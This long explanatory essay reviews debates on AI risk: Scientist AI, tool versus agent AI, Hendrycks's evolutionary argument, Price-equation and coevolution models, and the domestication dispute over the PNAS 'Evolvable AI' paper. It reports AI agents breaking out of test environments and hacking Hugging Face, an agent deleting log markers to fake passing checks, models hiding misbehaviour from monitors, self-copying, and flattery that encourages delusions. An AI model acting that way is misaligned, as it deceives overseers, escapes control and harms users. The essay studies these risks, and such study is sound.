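A more ambitious proposal would keep AI's general intelligence but remove its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. If someone asked whether a drug will work, it would give a probability that takes account of rival theories. It could also help design the experiment that would best distinguish those theories, and human scientists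 would decide whether to run it.

A system that only makes predictions can still influence events. For instance, an election forecast may change the result if people believe it. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect. They would also keep its training separate from the consequences of its answers, so that it never learned to make its predictions come true. They argue that more computing power would make such a system safer, because its training problem has a single best solution, and more computation brings the system closer to that solution.

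A second use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the chance was too high. This could be valuable, but the agent would still be autonomous because a machine, not a person, would approve its steps. Scientist AI would therefore make autonomous AI safer, not replace it. A third use is to help researchers build superintelligence more safely. The proposal is a research plan, so the claim that a very capable system of this kind would stay free of goals has not been tested.

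### Would tools stay tools?

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AI limited to giving advice would lose out to AI that acts. The first reason is economic. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest step in a process limits how much speeding up the other steps can help. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision in a trading firm, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the firm's speed, while a rival that removes the person doesn't have that limit.

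People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the programs' suggestions. Branwen says that from around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A person who approves thousands of recommendations that turn out well may stop checking them.

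Branwen's second reason is that agents will also be more intelligent. An AI that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever it is given. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool. This is a good argument about performance on a task, but it doesn't cover harm outside the task, and avoiding that harm is the reason for wanting tools.

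Amdahl's law also shows where tools would be good enough. Suppose a new drug takes three years of research, a month of approvals and seven years of trials. An AI tool that made the research instantaneous would cut the total from about ten years to seven. An agent that also skipped the approvals would save only one more month. Keeping a person in charge adds little delay when the slow step is a trial, a harvest or construction, but it slows trading, war and cyber defence a great deal, and competitors in those fields are also the least likely to wait for each other.

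Tools could become agents without anyone planning it. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if people ask a very capable tool for the best plan, the best plan may be to let the tool carry it out. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a test that didn't work. AI companies are also making agents on purpose, because customers want them.

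The Navier–Stokes proof and the faster pace of research at Anthropic support Branwen's argument about usefulness. Neither shows how much of the progress depended on autonomy, because nobody gave the same work to equally capable tools with people directing each step. OpenAI's search produced a proof, which people could check before relying on it. Agents that work on a problem in isolation and return an answer people can check may offer much of the speed with less danger.

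Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of disaster could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Tools can therefore replace autonomous AI only if rules restrain those who would gain by switching to agents, and enhancement needs similar rules to give it two decades. Both routes depend on institutions acting early, and institutions can act very late, as they did with lead. If Vinge was right that no ban would hold, the slower routes could supplement autonomous AI but not replace it.

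| Route | Likely speed | What it could deliver | Its own dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided biological evolution | Thousands of years | Better survival and reproduction in past conditions | Favours whatever multiplies, including variants that cause disease |
| Embryo selection | 20 to 25 years for each generation | Probably 3 to 6 IQ points from ten embryos | Inequality, pressure on parents, misleading sales claims |
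| Iterated embryo selection | Time to develop it, up to 5 years for ten rounds, then 20 to 25 years | Possibly very large gains, still untested in people | Inbreeding, unknown health effects, a power grab, faster work on dangerous AI |
| Better institutions | A few years after a vivid event, otherwise often decades | Limits on dangerous technology, healthier and better-educated people, better group decisions | Acting too late, or fixing bad rules in place |
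| Narrow and non-agentic AI | Research in days to years, then the usual time for trials and approval | Faster science and medicine, warnings about risky actions | Misuse, careless approval, gradual conversion into agents |

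## Why might competition among many AIs favour harmful traits?

Branwen's case against tool AI is partly an argument about selection, since firms that drop human approval outpace firms that keep it. Hendrycks applies this reasoning to the traits of AIs, and thinks competition will spread agents that deceive people and gather power, even if many developers try to build better ones.

His first premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. His second is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions and competition weakens the safety measures that would limit it. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Such agents would then weaken human control further, which would give selection even more influence.

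### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others. Animals pass on information in their genes, while an AI might do so through its code or through habits that other systems imitate. The agent doesn't have to intend this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene for sparing all cubs would lose out to a gene for killing rivals' cubs.

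An AI that says "please don't turn me off!" is selfish in this sense if the plea makes people keep it running, whether or not the AI feels anything. An AI that makes its users dependent on it is also selfish in this sense, as is one that helps engineers build systems that perform better but are harder to inspect.

This definition of selfishness is much wider than the everyday one. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but Hendrycks also describes it as a selfish carrier of information, because it protects relatives that share its genes. He likewise calls an AI selfish if it is generous to other AIs but indifferent to people. Selection favours whatever spreads, so on this definition it is almost a truism that selection favours selfishness, and the substantive claim is that AIs will spread at people's expense.

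Hendrycks accepts that AIs can also spread by being useful to their users, which is the first item on his list of traits that could help an AI multiply. The others are less welcome: only seeming useful, being hard to switch off, and acquiring resources and influence. Suppose two AIs do the same job equally well, but a company can remove one in a minute and has built its daily operations around the other. The second is more likely to still be running in five years.

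### Firms and armies

Harmful traits spread in this account because people under competitive pressure choose the agents that have them. For example, one company might tell its AI agent to raise sales without breaking the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent to raise sales without getting caught. The rival's agent can use every legal method the first agent can, as well as some illegal ones. If the fines are smaller than the profits from breaking the law, the rival's agent will earn more on average, and other companies will want one like it.

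Delegation grows in a similar way. After months without errors, people stop checking an AI's work. They then replace detailed instructions with vague ones, such as "find new ways to make money", and give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses to do this falls behind competitors that do.

Armies face a harsher version of the same choice. In one of Hendrycks's examples, commanders believe that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, but that holding back while the enemy goes ahead means certain defeat. If commanders on both sides believe this, they will give their weapons more autonomy, although both sides would be safer if neither did.

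Hendrycks compares two chess programs as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could read the rules of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, and explain its moves. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, played far better but was much harder to understand. This is a fair example of people choosing performance over transparency, but it isn't evidence of selection for deception or power-seeking, because people accepted an opaque program for its wins and nothing in it worked against them.

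Hendrycks sees almost all commercial AI development as natural selection, even though people do the choosing. He argues that they choose what keeps them competitive, which may not be what they would want if they had no rivals. *The Selfish Machine* replies that buyers with foresight would select for docility, as animal breeders do, but agrees that AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

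### Why altruism might not protect people

Selection has also produced a good deal of altruism. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving a queen. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for such behaviour and argues that each would make AIs kind to one another but not to people.

A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives often carry it too. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that helping spreads if relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his point still holds.) People share no code with an AI, so their relatedness is close to zero and no benefit to them would be large enough to meet this condition. Helping other AIs, which may be near copies, would meet it easily. Hendrycks writes that we are more closely related to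 cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat us the way we treat cows.

Reciprocity leads even selfish agents to help others who can return the favour or damage the agents' reputation. It doesn't depend on kinship, which makes it the most promising of the explanations. But it lasts only while people have something to offer. Humans seldom cooperate with ravens, and an AI far more capable than any person might likewise see little reason to cooperate with us.

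Group selection can favour cooperation, because groups that cooperate can beat groups that don't. For this to protect people, mixed groups of humans and AIs would have to outperform groups of AIs alone. Hendrycks doubts that they would, and notes that chimpanzees that are generous within their own troop are vicious towards outsiders.

Very intelligent AIs might work out what is right and do it. Hendrycks points out that this would protect humans only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. A utilitarian AI, which aims at the greatest total happiness, might decide that people take up too much space and replace them with happier machines.

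These are good reasons not to rely on the altruism of AIs, but people don't rely on the altruism of airlines either. An airline carries its passengers safely because it would lose customers and face penalties if it didn't. AIs could have similar reasons to act safely, as long as people decide which ones to pay for and copy. Whether harmful traits spread therefore depends on which traits people reward when they choose.

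### The Price equation

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, as the formal basis for applying Darwinism outside biology. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. One part comes from some members leaving more copies than others. The other comes from copies differing from their parents. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version that amounts to this:

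change in z̄ = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + E(z′ − z)

Here z is an agent's trait, f is its fitness, measured as the number of copies it leaves, and z̄ and f̄ are the population averages. The covariance, Cov(f, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. In the last term, z′ is the average trait among an agent's copies, and E is the average of the difference z′ − z over all agents, weighted by the number of copies each leaves.

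Suppose 10 per cent of the agents on a market are deceptive. Let z be 1 for a deceptive agent and 0 for an honest one, so z̄ is the deceptive share. Each honest agent leaves one copy per generation and each deceptive agent leaves 1.2, perhaps because they overstate their results and win more customers. Average fitness is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.02. The covariance is the average of f times z, which is 0.12, minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.102. If agents copy faithfully, the last term is zero, and the share rises by:

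0.018 / 1.02 ≈ 0.018

Suppose deceptive agents start at 10 per cent of the population, a ratio of 1 to 9 with honest agents, and that this ratio grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. Deceptive agents then make up about 11.8 per cent of the population after one generation. The two groups are equal in number after log 9 / log 1.2, or about 12, generations.

If an auditor removes a quarter of the deceptive agents in every generation, each deceptive agent leaves 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 copies on average. The covariance then becomes negative, and the trend reverses.

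| Generation | Deceptive share without an audit | Deceptive share with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 25% | 5.6% |
| 12 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 24 | 90% | 0.9% |

The agents in the two columns are identical, so the environment determines whether deception is fit. The audit only has to remove more than one in six deceivers per generation, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1.

False alarms weaken the audit, and if it also removes a tenth of the honest agents by mistake, the ratio does not change. A more serious problem arises if some deceptive agents learn to pass the audit. If doing so reduces their copies by 5 per cent, they still leave 1.14, more than the honest agents, so they spread. Even if there is only one such agent for every thousand honest ones, they draw level in about 53 generations.

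Hendrycks argues that human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without breeding them out, because offenders behave well when they might be caught. He quotes the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who wrote that predatory people "usually don't dare to express their predatory tendencies" but still pass them on to their offspring. Volkswagen's diesel cars likewise kept their emissions low only when their software detected a test.

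Another remedy is retraining, which would change the last term of the equation. In this example, retraining that made 15 per cent of deceptive agents' copies honest would cancel the advantage of deception and hold the share of deceptive agents at 10 per cent. But training that turns honest agents into deceptive ones can spread deception even if deception has no competitive advantage.

The Price equation supports Hendrycks's conclusion less than he suggests. It is a mathematical identity that holds for any population, including one that is becoming more honest. It shows that a trait will spread if it is associated with more copying and the copies are faithful, but it doesn't show which traits meet those conditions.

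### Cowen's challenge, and two models

The economist Tyler Cowen made a related complaint soon after the paper appeared. In his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he said he couldn't see why Hendrycks found his own argument so forceful, and asked for a model. Evolutionary biology and economics have many models, but Hendrycks had offered only a verbal argument while, by Cowen's account, putting the probability of doom above 80 per cent.

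Cowen wanted any model to include people's tendency to copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least at first, since few people want ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to include contracts that reward an AI for good work, like those employers use with staff who know more about the job than they do. People would stop investing in an AI that did no work at all.

Both points are sound, but an AI can please its owner without benefiting them. One that exaggerates its achievements, for example, pleases its owner until the owner finds out. Two models from 2026 help show when this matters.

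**Self-designing AIs.** In Harris's model, each AI program designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. Successors can be very different from their parents, so Harris represents the possibilities as an endlessly branching tree. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Suppose program A leaves three copies whose descendants only replace themselves, while program B leaves one copy whose descendants double every generation. A's line is larger at first, but B's overtakes it in the third generation.

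Fitness therefore need not rise over time. However, it converges on the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself.

Harris next supposes that an AI's share of computing power depends on its real ability plus its skill at deceiving the people who assess it. Selection would then favour both, producing AIs that are very capable, and so please their owners as Cowen expects, but are also very good at deceiving them. This would happen even though people control all the computing power throughout. The result depends on deception helping an AI gain computing power, which Harris assumes but doesn't test.

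Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks, without human judgement. This would remove the incentive to charm a human judge, but AIs could still be rewarded for cheating on the tasks. For example, one Darwin Gödel Machine agent fooled an automatic check by deleting markers from its logs.

**Humans and AIs together.** Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, more directly model what Cowen asked for, because people in their model can reward the AIs that help them. An AI can use all its resources to copy itself, or it can use a fraction c of them to provide a service to people and the rest to copy itself. Lo and Zhao call providing this service aligned behaviour.

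AIs that depend on people won't necessarily help them. If helpful AIs make humanity richer and humanity then supports all AIs equally, selfish AIs get the same support without the effort of helping. Helping spreads only if people direct their support to the AIs that helped.

The model also includes shocks, such as a hardware failure, that hit all the AIs in a family at once. After a shock, people help AIs to recover, and try to favour those that behaved well. Behaving well therefore works like an insurance policy, which costs something in normal times and pays out in a disaster. If people offer no other reward, the share of behaviour that selection favours being helpful is:

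p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shock in each AI generation, and s is how accurately people direct their help, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The letter h is the AIs' ability to recover on their own, as a fraction of the help people can give. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts help that reaches selfish AIs by mistake, and the third subtracts what AIs can do for themselves. If the total is negative, selection favours no helping at all.

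The table applies the formula to a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a 10 per cent cost of helping, values that Lo and Zhao use in one of their examples.

| Accuracy of human help | AIs' own recovery, relative to human help | Helpful share of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | none |
| 100% | 21% | none |

These numbers are discouraging because even AIs that depend completely on people, and that people judge perfectly, spend only a fifth of their effort on helping. The example also makes Hendrycks's worry about reciprocity more precise. Reciprocity can fail before AIs surpass people, and in this example it fails when AIs can do about a fifth as much as people can to restore AIs.

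Rewards in normal times can make selection favour helpful AIs, which supports Cowen. Suppose people identify helpful AIs with 90 per cent accuracy and give each AI they pick a bonus worth at least an eighth of its normal yield. Helpful AIs then do better than selfish ones in good times and bad, even if the AIs can recover without people. The general condition is that (2s − 1) times the bonus must be at least c, which has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human rewards in place of kinship. Hendrycks may be right that people and AIs are not kin, but people could make up for that by rewarding the right AIs.

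Rewarding AIs for helping people is hard to sustain. Lo and Zhao show that as the number of AIs grows, each one's share of a fixed amount of human help shrinks until it is no longer worth earning. Bonuses from a fixed budget would presumably shrink too. AIs may also put resources into their own means of recovery. Once that protects them better than using the same resources to help people, selection switches abruptly from favouring helpfulness to favouring self-recovery.

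People may also stop judging AIs carefully. Checking costs money, but people who never check also benefit from better AIs. If everyone benefits equally, those who check end up worse off than those who don't. Lo and Zhao model this as a difference in how fast the two types of people multiply, so the change would take many generations. A quicker and more plausible version would involve firms that save money by skipping their safety checks.

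Punishment also has limits. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, honest compliance reduces an AI's copies by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent. People punish AIs they judge selfish by cutting their copies further, but inspectors misjudge one AI in ten. If the cut is 10 per cent, selfish AIs still do best. If it is 30 per cent, honest AIs do best. At 90 per cent, fakers do best, because honest AIs are sometimes wrongly punished and skilled fakers never are. Only cuts between about 12 and 56 per cent favour honesty. Lo and Zhao also cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide it.

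Good behaviour that people impose on AIs can also fade quickly after human control ends. For example, helpful AIs might leave 5 per cent fewer successors than selfish ones in each generation, with people treating both alike. If 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish AIs would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value over that human generation.

Even if AIs remain somewhat helpful, people might not survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity raises human population growth, that selfish activity lowers it, and that both effects increase as AIs come to outnumber people. Selection can then settle at a level of helping too low to prevent human decline. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of shocks, people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 per cent. But if AIs can't recover at all without people, they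 can't drive the human population to zero, because they collapse as it shrinks.

Nobody has measured these quantities, and Lo and Zhao don't offer their thresholds as forecasts. Neither their model nor Harris's yields a probability of doom, so Cowen's question about the 80 per cent remains unanswered. The models do show that Hendrycks's conclusion follows under some conditions and fails under others. For it to fail, people would have to reward AIs accurately enough, and for long enough, while people still own things that AIs need.

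### Harm without selfishness

Evolving AIs might be dangerous even if they never became selfish in any ordinary sense. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the fear that AIs will want to dominate people, on the grounds that such desires come from a history of natural selection that AIs don't share. People select AIs for usefulness, which makes them submissive and inclined to flatter. It warns that an AI could agree with someone who has delusions or suicidal thoughts and encourage them to go further. It reports that this has already contributed to psychosis and suicide.

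The numbers in the two-type example also apply to flattery. If users recommend flattering AIs 1.2 times as often as frank ones, flattery goes from 10 per cent to half the population in 12 generations. An AI can flatter without lying, so an audit for false statements might miss it. Flattery helps these AIs spread, and the harm to users is a side effect that does not itself help them.

Hendrycks describes similar cases, though he doesn't separate them from selfishness as clearly. Very helpful AIs could leave people unable to manage without them, and AI companions that never argue could make human company seem like too much trouble, even though these AIs would be doing exactly what their makers and users asked. He also points out that a group can produce results that none of its members wants. Fishing crews may together wipe out the fish that every crew wants to last, and giving each AI good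 aims wouldn't prevent this kind of outcome.

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) raises the separate concern that evolution is hard to steer. Self-replicating things often evolve in directions that nobody predicted, so it would be hard to ensure that only AIs that benefit humanity survive. Viruses and invasive species do enormous damage, and Rainey thinks self-replicating AIs could likewise spread out of control, use up resources and disrupt ecosystems.

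Hendrycks would call a virus selfish, so this disagreement is partly about what "selfish" means, but it also matters for testing AIs. If selfish aims were the only danger, developers could in principle screen for them. But an AI with no aims of its own could pass every such test and still do harm by being too agreeable or too numerous.

### How this differs from seeking power as a means

Instrumental convergence is a better-known argument for expecting dangerous AI, and it doesn't mention evolution. It claims that any sufficiently capable agent will want to stay in operation and gain resources, because these help with almost any goal. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The article presents it as strange that writers on AI takeover rely so much on this argument and so little on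 natural selection.

The instrumental convergence and evolutionary arguments lead to some of the same predictions about behaviour. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) says that self-preservation, deception and power-seeking all help information to spread. But instrumental convergence is about how a single agent reasons, and it requires that agent to have goals and enough foresight to see that being switched off would stop it from achieving them. The evolutionary argument is about which agents remain after many rounds of copying, and it can apply even if those agents never reasoned about anything.

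The predictions also differ. Hendrycks notes that seeking power can reduce fitness. An agent that hoards everything for itself may lose to one that gives some of its resources to offspring, and an agent may do best by sacrificing itself for its near copies. In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world to make more of them. Hendrycks argues that among many competing AIs, one with such a useless obsession would lose to rivals without it. He instead expects "fitness convergence". If AIs can rewrite their own goals, those that care about anything other than spreading will lose to those that don't, until spreading is the only goal left.

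For competition to favour harmful traits, it would have to be strong and last many generations, and the AIs would have to be able to change what they value. Instrumental convergence requires neither condition. A lone superintelligence with no rivals or copies would face no selection pressure, but if it had goals, it could still have reasons to resist being switched off. Competition among simple programs that don't plan could make them increasingly hard to remove, even though they would have no such reasons.

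## Are AIs bred under human control or already evolving on their own?

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich are not convinced by Hendrycks's argument that market competition will make AIs selfish. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Yet many breeds became meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

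Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of "natural selection". His premise uses a broad meaning that includes breeding, but his conclusion draws on what biologists know about blind selection, in which nobody does the choosing. They agree with him that the difference between breeding and blind selection hardly matters for whether a process meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think it is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

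### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich grade evolutionary processes using a method from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. He places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions each measure one feature of the process. One dimension is how accurately parents pass on their traits. Another is whether a small change in a trait usually makes only a small difference to success, which lets a population improve step by step. A third is how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck.

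Most animal species are clear cases of Darwinian evolution on these measures, while other populations are marginal cases. Empires grow at different rates, but it is hard to say when one has produced another. Most computer viruses copy themselves without varying.

| Dimension | Clear cases of Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes by developers |
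| Size of each change | Usually small | Small, or a complete redesign |
| Where inherited traits come from | One or two parents | Earlier versions, rival products and published research |
| What decides success | The environment, with nobody choosing | Developers, buyers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Even if the changes were random, people who chose among them would still determine which traits survived.

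They also expect AI development to become less Darwinian as AIs take over their own design, because a superintelligent AI would have no reason to leave its improvement to blind trial and error. That is plausible for a single AI. But if many AIs compete, each could plan its successors carefully and still lose to a rival, as even well-run companies do, so none of them would control which ones last.

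### Breeding under market pressure

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Animals that escape this control are called feral. Many biologists regard house cats as only partly domesticated, since most cats choose their own mates. By the same test, Boudry and Friederich regard today's AIs as domesticated. GPT-5, for example, came from decisions made by people at OpenAI, not from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

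Domesticated AIs can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result of domestication depends on what the breeders want.

Boudry and Friederich argue that other dangerous technologies became safer in competitive markets, in reply to the concern that competition might prevent breeders from getting what they want. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the costly settlements that followed the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although early critics expected competition to erode its safety standards. Strict regulation helped make both industries safer.

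Aircraft passengers have an unusually strong reason to care about safety because they are on board when something goes wrong, whereas the people an AI harms may not be the ones who bought it. A company whose AI sales agent misleads customers profits at its customers' expense, so it may knowingly select for that behaviour. Boudry has since made a similar point about tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. Human control over breeding therefore protects only the people whose interests the breeders consider.

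Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI differs from aircraft and reactors. It has far more uses, so regulators can't list every way it might fail, and its developers understand much less about how it works. They answer that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But they also say that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

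An AI that understood how people were selecting it might fool them by behaving well until it had been selected. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what the evolutionary argument is supposed to explain. They add that in a truly Darwinian version of this scenario, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and reacting.

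The first objection holds for an AI that plans its deception, but selection can favour hidden faults without any planning or drive to survive. Suppose two models cheat equally often in real use but, by an accident of training, one cheats in 10 per cent of its safety tests and the other in 1 per cent. Developers will discard the first and keep the second. If they do this with every new version, cheating could vanish from the tests while remaining common in use.

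### How breeders might lose control

*Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, is the main scientific challenge to the domestication argument. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry, who is known for his work on major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to many-celled organisms. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. Müller and colleagues think evolvable AI could bring about another.

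Müller and colleagues' breeder scenario, in which people control copying, closely resembles domestication. Engineers follow it when they generate many versions of a prompt and keep the best. In the ecosystem scenario, systems spread if they can get what they need from an open environment. Müller and colleagues expect selfish copying there to lead to cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even among very simple programs.

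Unlike Boudry and Friederich, they doubt that breeders can stay in control. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them better at opening gates. But breeders of AI want more intelligence, and according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, selecting for intelligence will make AIs better able to deceive people and escape, and more likely to do so.

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* replies that greater ability doesn't create a wish to escape. Chess programs, for example, have improved for decades and now beat every grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. However, a chess program never learns anything about computer security or the people who run it, whereas a general-purpose agent needs to understand both software and people to do its job. Even if the agent had no wish to escape, this knowledge would give it more ways to complete a task by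 breaking the rules.

AIs can also pass on what they learn. A bacterium usually needs a chance mutation to resist an antibiotic. An AI that found a way round a restriction could write the method into its successors' code, so every descendant would start with it. *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post about the PNAS paper, adds that such systems could learn which kinds of change tend to succeed and so get better at evolving.

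### Does imperfect containment breed escape?

Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select most strongly for the ability to evade that control. Antibiotics and pesticides have selected for resistant bacteria and insects in the same way. Boudry agrees that eradicating feral AIs would probably be very hard for this reason.

But imperfect control is sometimes enough. Humanity eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. A population that shrinks fast enough can die out before a resistant variant appears.

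Suppose that 1,000 unauthorised copies of an AI are running. Each makes two new copies and then stops, and defenders destroy 90 per cent of the new ones. The population then shrinks by four fifths in every generation and makes about 2,500 copies before it disappears. If one new copy in 10,000 has a change that defeats the defences, the chance that at least one such copy appears is:

1 − 0.9999^2500 ≈ 22 per cent

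| Share of new copies destroyed | Chance of an evader, starting from 10 copies | Starting from 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 63% |
| 90% | 0.25% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 18% |

If defenders destroy half of the copies or fewer, the population doesn't shrink, and a copy that can evade them will eventually appear. If they destroy more than half, catching the outbreak early helps far more than raising the share destroyed from 90 to 99 per cent.

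AIs that design their own changes would be much more dangerous than the table indicates. If one copy in 100 could defeat the defences, an outbreak of only ten copies would have a 22 per cent chance of producing one that could, even if defenders destroyed 90 per cent of the copies.

### Many breeders, or none?

Boudry first answered the PNAS paper in essays in May 2026, then in a short commentary in the journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry answered again on his blog.

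They disagree about who controls open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, copy and alter. Müller and colleagues had argued in April that so many people now shape these models that the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may select for the ability to hold users' attention, and criminals for skill at attacking computers.

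Boudry describes AI development as breeding by many breeders, which was normal for most of history. No central office planned medieval wheat varieties or dog breeds. He thinks the breeders' different tastes make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish, just as dogs developed in many directions. If criminals breed dangerous AIs, the harm comes from what the criminals want, not from blind evolution.

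Having many different breeders doesn't protect people from traits that all the breeders favour. Dog owners wanted different coats and sizes, but few wanted a dog that bit them, so most breeds became tame. AI users want different things, but nearly all of them prefer an AI that appears to have finished its work. If the work is hard to check, thousands of independent breeders could all reward AIs that fake success.

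Having many breeders also makes mistakes harder to undo. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model. Rana and Singh consider the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply in governance without measurable thresholds. Open-weight models illustrate the difficulty because people still do most of the copying, as in the Hugging Face families, but no single person or body controls it.

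Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying agents, as an example of AI development moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that its agents get to reproduce mainly by scoring well on two coding benchmarks chosen by people. None of them reproduces in the wild, so he is right that it is a breeder system. But one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers meant to detect its false reports, which shows that breeders can fail to get what they want even when they never lose control of reproduction.

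Müller and colleagues argued in their July reply that developers will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, which makes rare disasters easy to miss. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says that breeders have nearly always worked this way.

Unlike a dog breeder, though, an AI developer who overlooks a fault can release it in a million identical copies. If a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of missing the problem. If customers then give the model's copies a billion tasks, the copies will fail disastrously about 1,000 times.

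Müller and colleagues fear that AIs could use deception to gain leverage over people and extend their own abilities, eventually including the ability to reproduce. Boudry replies that deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth doesn't know that the false eyes on its wings are deceptive, but the genes for the pattern spread because it fools predators. He thinks a deployed language model has no similar incentive, because fooling people doesn't affect its future copies. In his view, it produces deceptive text because it learned from people, just as it can declare its love in a romantic story.

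This distinction matters for predicting whether deception will build up over generations, but less to a customer who acts on a false report. Overstated results can also attract customers to a model, which makes its developer more likely to build on it.

### Self-copying, viruses and feral animals

AI models have already copied themselves in tests, sometimes without being explicitly told to. Müller and colleagues cite this as evidence that the threat is close, but they acknowledge that evolution did not produce the ability. Evolution also requires more than copying, and the copies would have to keep finding computers to run on once people tried to remove them.

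An AI can also escape without reproducing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The agents were pursuing a score that people had set, so they were not feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense. But the incident weakens the comparison with farm animals, because it shows that domesticated AIs can escape while trying to do what their breeders reward.

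Boudry thinks feral AIs would be a nuisance, not the end of the world. He describes computer viruses and worms as a natural experiment that has run since the 1980s, on a network that now has billions of machines. Some viruses change their own code, but defenders have always adapted before the damage became catastrophic. He expects defenders to use well-behaved AIs to hunt feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

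The record on viruses is less reassuring than it looks, because Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as marginal cases that copy without varying. Changes that only disguise a virus don't give it new abilities. We can therefore learn a good deal from four decades of viruses about software that copies itself, but little about software that can also redesign itself. The record is also less reassuring because a host population can survive a parasite that kills a large share of its members.

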